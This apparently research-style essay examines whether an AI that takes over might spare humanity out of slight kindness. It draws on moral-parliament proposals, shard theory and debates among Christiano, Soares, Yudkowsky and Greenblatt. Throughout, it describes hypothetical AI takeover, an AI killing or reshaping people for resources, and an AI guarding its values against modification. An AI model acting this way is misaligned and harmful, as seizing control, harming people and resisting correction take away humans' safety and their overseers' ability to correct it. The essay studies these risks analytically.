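Dale and Saad suggest a test with three copies of the language model GPT-4, one trained to answer as a utilitarian, one as a believer in moral duties and one as a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them invented evidence that our belief that early death is bad is an accident of evolution. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one votes against. The proposed test has no results yet.

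When every member has a veto, a small bloc is well protected from some harms. In the two-issue example, H could block any plan that endangered people, and it would not have to give anything in return. But it could not get the parliament to rescue anyone if M objected. Dale and Saad accept that their design suits only situations where waiting is safer than acting, which excludes combat and driving on a motorway. They are also wary of letting members make deals, because members might collude or talk one another into the same error. Small blocs in Bostrom's parliament depend on such deals for their influence.

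### When weight means strength of motivation

The prediction is about a single AI with several values of unequal strength. A value's weight is now how strongly it moves the AI to act, regardless of how likely the value is to be right.

The original reason for sharing power in a moral parliament is doubt about which moral theory is right. Someone with 10% credence in utilitarianism thinks there is a one in ten chance that the utilitarian delegates are right, so she has a reason to give them a hearing. An AI that cares slightly about people and mostly about something else may have no such doubt. In that case, it has no more reason of this kind to give its concern for people a share of its decisions than a smoker who mostly wants to quit has to give his craving a share of his.

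The stipulations about lotteries, promises and threats go too, because an AI's values will interact in whatever way its training has produced.

It is also less clear what a weight measures. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has suggested three measures of how much an agent cares about weaker beings. They are the share of its resources it would spend on them, how heavily it weighs their interests against its other aims and, if the agent resembles an "economy of subagents", the fraction of subagents that care about them.

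Whether an AI that cares a little about humans spares them can depend on how much of its resources that would take. Suppose an AI scores how well each of its values is satisfied from 0 to 1 and adds up the weighted scores, with human welfare given a weight of one in a million. Its other aims benefit in proportion to the resources they get. If sparing people would take a billionth of its resources, the AI spares them and uses only that billionth. If it would take a thousandth, the AI uses nothing on them.

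### The argument in five premises

Christiano does not mention a parliament or vote trading. The clearest statements of the inference come from discussions of shard theory, an account of how people and neural networks acquire values. According to this theory, rewards strengthen the parts of a network that led to them. Each of these parts, called a shard, then influences decisions in certain situations. For example, a shard for sweets might affect a child only when sweets are nearby. *Pessimistic Shard Theory* describes the theory as claiming that human-like values will get a seat at the shards' negotiating table, mainly to argue that the results could be horrible.

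The full argument is therefore a reconstruction. It has five premises:

1. The AI's values act as separate parties that can bargain.
2. The AI makes decisions in a way that gives small shares some influence.
3. One of its minor values favours, above all, that the people who now exist fare well by their own lights.
4. Granting this costs the AI's other values less than the minor value's share can buy.
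5. The value and the bargain both survive when the AI reflects on itself and redesigns itself.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. But an AI might spare people even if the argument failed, because it cared about them a great deal or expected somebody else to reward it for doing so.

### Whether an AI would care at all

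None of this matters unless the AI has some concern for people to begin with. Christiano discussed whether it would with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. By kindness, Christiano meant caring at least a little about what existing weak beings want for themselves. Humans kill cows for food, but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons. He thought it safe to say that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of weaker creatures.

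He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI's kindness would be below one in a trillion. He asked why AIs would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent minds we have observed.

He bases his own expectation on how messy preferences are. The more preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one of them is kind. Such a tiny amount of kindness also puts a mind at almost no disadvantage, so neither evolution nor training would do much to remove it. And AI developers train models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the models for seeming kind.

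Yudkowsky's answer, as Christiano summarised it, was that human kindness came from a series of accidents. For instance, our ancestors needed to trade favours, and they used empathy to predict what others would do. Different accidents might have shaped aliens, and would almost certainly shape machines.

Christiano replied that a long list of causes for human kindness makes it more likely that AIs would be kind too. If a single accident had made us kind, we might be a freak case, but if ten causes each contributed a little, another species or an AI would probably have some causes of its own, and its overall kindness would be less likely to differ enormously from ours. He could accept a chance of 50% or somewhat lower that AIs are slightly kind, but not a chance near zero. This is a good reply to the claim that kindness must be a fluke, but it assumes that AIs have a comparable number of causes,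 which nobody has shown.

He found one argument against his view compelling. Evolution shaped our motives when we were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness were often a serious handicap in training, the AI would eventually stop being kind.

A takeover might itself be evidence that the AI is not kind. One commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, gave only about a 1% chance that an AI that took over would spare people because of preferences it acquired in training. Giving an AI the right sort of concern for people would require many things to go well, and if they had, the AI probably would not have taken over. Christiano had answered a similar objection by pointing out that humans became somewhat kind without anybody aiming for it.

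His claim is about what would happen after an AI takeover, but he did not think a takeover would be safe. He put the chance that it would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought that even if it did not, letting AIs take over would be irreversible and probably a mistake.

### Whether the values would bargain

Udell and Noosphere89 write in their description of shard theory that shards in a large network can be sophisticated enough that we can model them as playing negotiation games. Other supporters warn against picturing shards as little people inside the machine. All the shards share one model of the world, and by default they repeat strategies that earned rewards in the past instead of making plans. Shards like these could influence the AI's behaviour, but they could not trade votes.

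The argument doesn't depend on bargaining. An AI that adds up its values will also spare people if doing so sacrifices little enough of its other values, compared with the weight it gives people. But its way of deciding must let a small weight count. If it always acts on its strongest motive, the minor value has no effect, just as H has none under majority rule.

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner describes how shards might bargain. In his scenario, developers train a robot by rewarding it when it approaches diamonds. The robot acquires a strong shard for diamonds, others for power, reward and games, and one for human approval that stays weak because approval rarely led to the rewards.

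The AI later notices that its shards interfere with each other. Sometimes it stops to look at nearby diamonds and misses a chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere, when it could have acquired those first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. It therefore rewrites itself to follow one consistent plan that is better by the standards of all its leading shards. Turner calls this a values handshake.

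By then the AI has already killed everyone. Turner wrote about diamonds to leave human values out of the problem, and says the deaths are acceptable for the purposes of the story, so it is not a forecast about slightly kind AIs. But it illustrates how a weak value could miss out. Only the shards active at the time take part in the handshake, and the approval shard is active mainly around humans in the original training setting. Even if it took part, it might get very little. A value that almost never controls the AI's behaviour can expect almost nothing without a deal, so a deal that gave it slightly more would still be an improvement.

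A similar mechanism could work in the minor value's favour. M concedes human safety in the parliament because its delegates believe in an imaginary lottery, and an AI need not share that belief. But if different shards are in control in different situations, the strongest one may not be in control when an important decision comes. Turner mentions an AI that follows its diamond shard in training and its power-seeking shard once deployed. The stronger values would then have a real risk to insure against, and a minor value that controlled even a few important situations would have something to trade.

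Current models provide only indirect evidence on this question. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave language models requests that set one value against another, and found thousands of contradictions. Models also do not reliably follow the written principles that developers train them on. A commenter in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thinks that shard theory describes fairly well how current language models make decisions, since they do not try to maximise any one thing. We would expect this if several influences of varying strength affect a model's behaviour. It is not evidence of bargaining, because an inconsistent model may have no way to reduce a weak influence's effect on one decision in return for a greater effect on another. The same commenter expects more intelligent and reflective systems to become maximisers by default, so today's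 models may be a poor guide to an AI that could take over.

An AI might also never act on its smallest priorities. Greenblatt points out in the Redwood Research notes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing aims that are tiny, need few resources and are unrelated to anything else they are doing. He thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better at it, and considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

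### What a slightly kind AI would do with its share

Any concession a minor value wins will go to whatever that value ranks highest, which may not be the welfare of people alive now. Soares gave himself as an example. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that also led the fish to develop and learn the meaning of friendship.

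The condition for a vote trade offers no protection here, because it depends only on how much M loses by the concession. Suppose H's delegates give 100 points to a future in which existing people live as they choose, and 101 to one in which the AI has improved those people to its own taste. If M loses the same amount in both, H's delegates will ask for the second, so a one-point difference will decide which future everyone gets.

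Yudkowsky and Soares make this their main argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They distinguish an AI that has all of our values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. The first might give us a small but pleasant corner of the universe, but the second might not, because its few human-like values would interact with its stranger ones. They compare the second AI to people who want to preserve nature but would happily remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

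They also list ways in which an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" and still ruin us. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to die. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals.

*Pessimistic Shard Theory* describes a grimmer case, in which an AI values preventing deaths, making diamonds and gaining power. It works out that people without arms and legs would get into fewer fights and jump off fewer bridges, and that removing their limbs would free up resources for diamonds. All three values favour the plan. The author fears that if an AI cares about people only enough to keep them alive, most of what it does to them will be bad.

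Christiano thought that such examples make kindness seem a much narrower target than it is. When ordinary people try to help someone and the person hates the proposed help, they try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians might press on regardless, but thought this unusual. In his view, an AI would only have to notice that people do not want it to kill them, rather than work out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov suggested that the simplest form of kindness is to give a group some resources and leave it alone.

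Soares answered that people's preferences are not very consistent, so people might approve of every step along a path and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. In the supplement, he and Yudkowsky also describe an AI that copies people's minds into a computer and leaves them alone, after which the first people to master the system become permanent dictators.

Those are real dangers, but Christiano's question was about death. The discussion moved Soares somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive but warp them, rather than kill them. He thought the argument might support a chance of at least one in 1,000 that an AI would have some preference about existing beings.

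Our treatment of animals only partly supports Christiano. People love dogs but might still make them prettier or more obedient if they could. However, dogs cannot tell us what they think of such changes, whereas people could tell an AI. An AI that cared about their answer would avoid most of the horrors on these lists, but one that cared only about keeping people alive, or about some idea of what people should be like, would have no reason to ask.

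### What it costs to spare people

Soares explains in *But why would the AI kill us?* why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would destroy them. It could burn plants and animals for energy. If it enclosed the Sun to collect all its light, the Earth would freeze. People left alive might also build a second superintelligence to compete with it. He summed up the book's argument similarly on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and do not care about us at all, we tend to die as a side effect.

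A slight concern for people could outweigh these reasons if sparing them took few enough of an AI's resources. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of a vast number of stars that an AI might eventually reach. Christiano estimated in a reply to Soares's post that killing everyone would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources.

For an AI, the main drawback of keeping the Earth livable would be delay, because the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the climate. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thought most societies would spend more than that on all sorts of things, including fair treatment of fictional characters.

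In the parliament, a minor value can win a full trade only if its weight is greater than the share of their stakes that the other values would have to give up. The first two figures in the table come from Greenblatt's notes. The last two assume that the AI's other values lose everything if its takeover fails.

| What the AI's other values give up | Share of their total stakes, and so the weight needed |
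|---|---|
| Enough resources to keep people going as digital copies | About one in a trillion, perhaps less |
| Enough resources to keep the Earth livable | Probably less than one in a billion |
| A tenth of a percentage point of their chance of taking over | One in 1,000 |
| One percentage point of their chance of taking over | One in 100 |

Once an AI has won, a minor value with a weight of one in a million can secure a thousand times the resources needed to keep Earth livable. While the AI is still fighting, it would accept at most about a one-in-a-million extra chance of failure for the sake of that value, so it would reject a plan that added a chance of one in 1,000.

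Killing people might well make a takeover easier. Christiano thought this especially plausible for a weaker AI, which might carry out threats to make people back down, or have no other way to be sure they could not fight back. A very powerful AI could protect itself with almost no resources. Sparing people would require a greater sacrifice from an AI at war with other AIs, because a delay of a few days, which hardly matters to an AI with no rivals, could lose it a large part of everything it hoped to gain. Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

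The low figures also depend on the assumption that the AI's other values give it no particular use for people. One participant in the kindness discussion pointed out that humans put some effort into protecting animals but much more into using them for food. Christiano had excluded AIs with strong preferences of that kind. Another participant argued that the main burden would be computational, because allowing for people would complicate all of the AI's planning. An AI could avoid much of this extra computation by reserving a region for people and leaving it alone, though it would still have to guard the border.

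In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that an AI which takes over has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive is not enough to save them from its industrial expansion. For example, the AI might be unwilling to wait even a month, or might be racing other AIs. Together, these estimates imply about a 70% chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough.

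The 85% includes AIs that spare people out of kindness and AIs that do so because they expect a reward from aliens or other powerful beings. The commenter who gave a 1% chance to preferences from training put the chance that AIs spare people for any reason at no more than 10–15%.

Even on Greenblatt's more hopeful figures, a takeover would be a catastrophe. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%:

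- 15 points come from industrial expansion.
- 5 points come from the takeover itself.
- 4 points come from AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

He expects about half of all people to die, on average. He thinks a tiny amount of kindness would do little to reduce deaths in the takeover itself, although a large amount could.

### Whether kindness survives reflection

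An AI that starts out slightly kind may change its mind about what kindness means. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Christiano that he expected the concept to break down when a much more intelligent mind examined it. The AI might conclude that it should care equally about every mind that could exist, or prefer some idealised human to the real ones. Habryka suspected that after enough reflection he himself would give no special consideration to the beings alive in 2022.

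He compared Christiano to someone from a pre-modern age who is shocked that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Those future people have stopped thinking about the world in terms of gods and spirits, but they have not become callous.

Christiano replied that this was really a claim about what humans would do if they thought for long enough. He did not believe they would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures. Greenblatt understood Habryka to mean that people would choose human extinction after reflection, and found that implausible. He could imagine giving up copies of himself to free resources for something better, but partly because he would consent to it. He thought most people would want to preserve anyone who wanted to go on living.

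Respect for gods we do not believe in is an awkward example for both sides. Christiano had elsewhere listed it among the things that people would spend more than a trillionth of their resources on, and that seems right, since we look after ancient temples. But we do it because we enjoy the temples, without considering what the gods would want. An AI could likewise preserve something of humanity for its own enjoyment, without considering what humans want.

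Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that even if an AI acquired a small preference for human freedom, it would lose that preference once it began to reflect and modify itself. Soares had already questioned whether an AI's strongest values would survive that process. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he objects that only some of the shards in Turner's story concern diamonds, and he sees no reason why reflection should lead the AI to settle on diamonds. Turner refers him to a later part of the story, where the AI cares mainly about diamonds and avoids changes to its values that it foresees would lead to fewer of them.

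That answer works much better for a strong value than for a weak one. The diamond shard can protect itself because it controls most of what the AI does. A weak shard for human welfare would depend on stronger shards for protection, and those shards might do better by leaving it out of the AI's next version, as M would with H. Greenblatt noted that people and aliens will probably make some trades and binding commitments before they finish reflecting, so their present preferences could keep some influence even if they later abandoned them. An AI might do the same, provided it could not undo the commitment when it redesigned itself.

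Competition could also remove kindness. If many generations of AIs build successors and compete for resources, those that spend anything on people may lose ground to those that do not. Another participant in the discussion replied that an AI with patient values could do whatever the competition required and act on its kindness afterward. This would preserve the kindness, but people would also have to survive the competition. The same participant acknowledged that if the oceans were boiling, people might need huge shelters, and that an AI which gave them only a millionth or a billionth of its concern might not have enough resources to spare for those. But they were fairly optimistic that AIs would learn to cooperate before things went that far.
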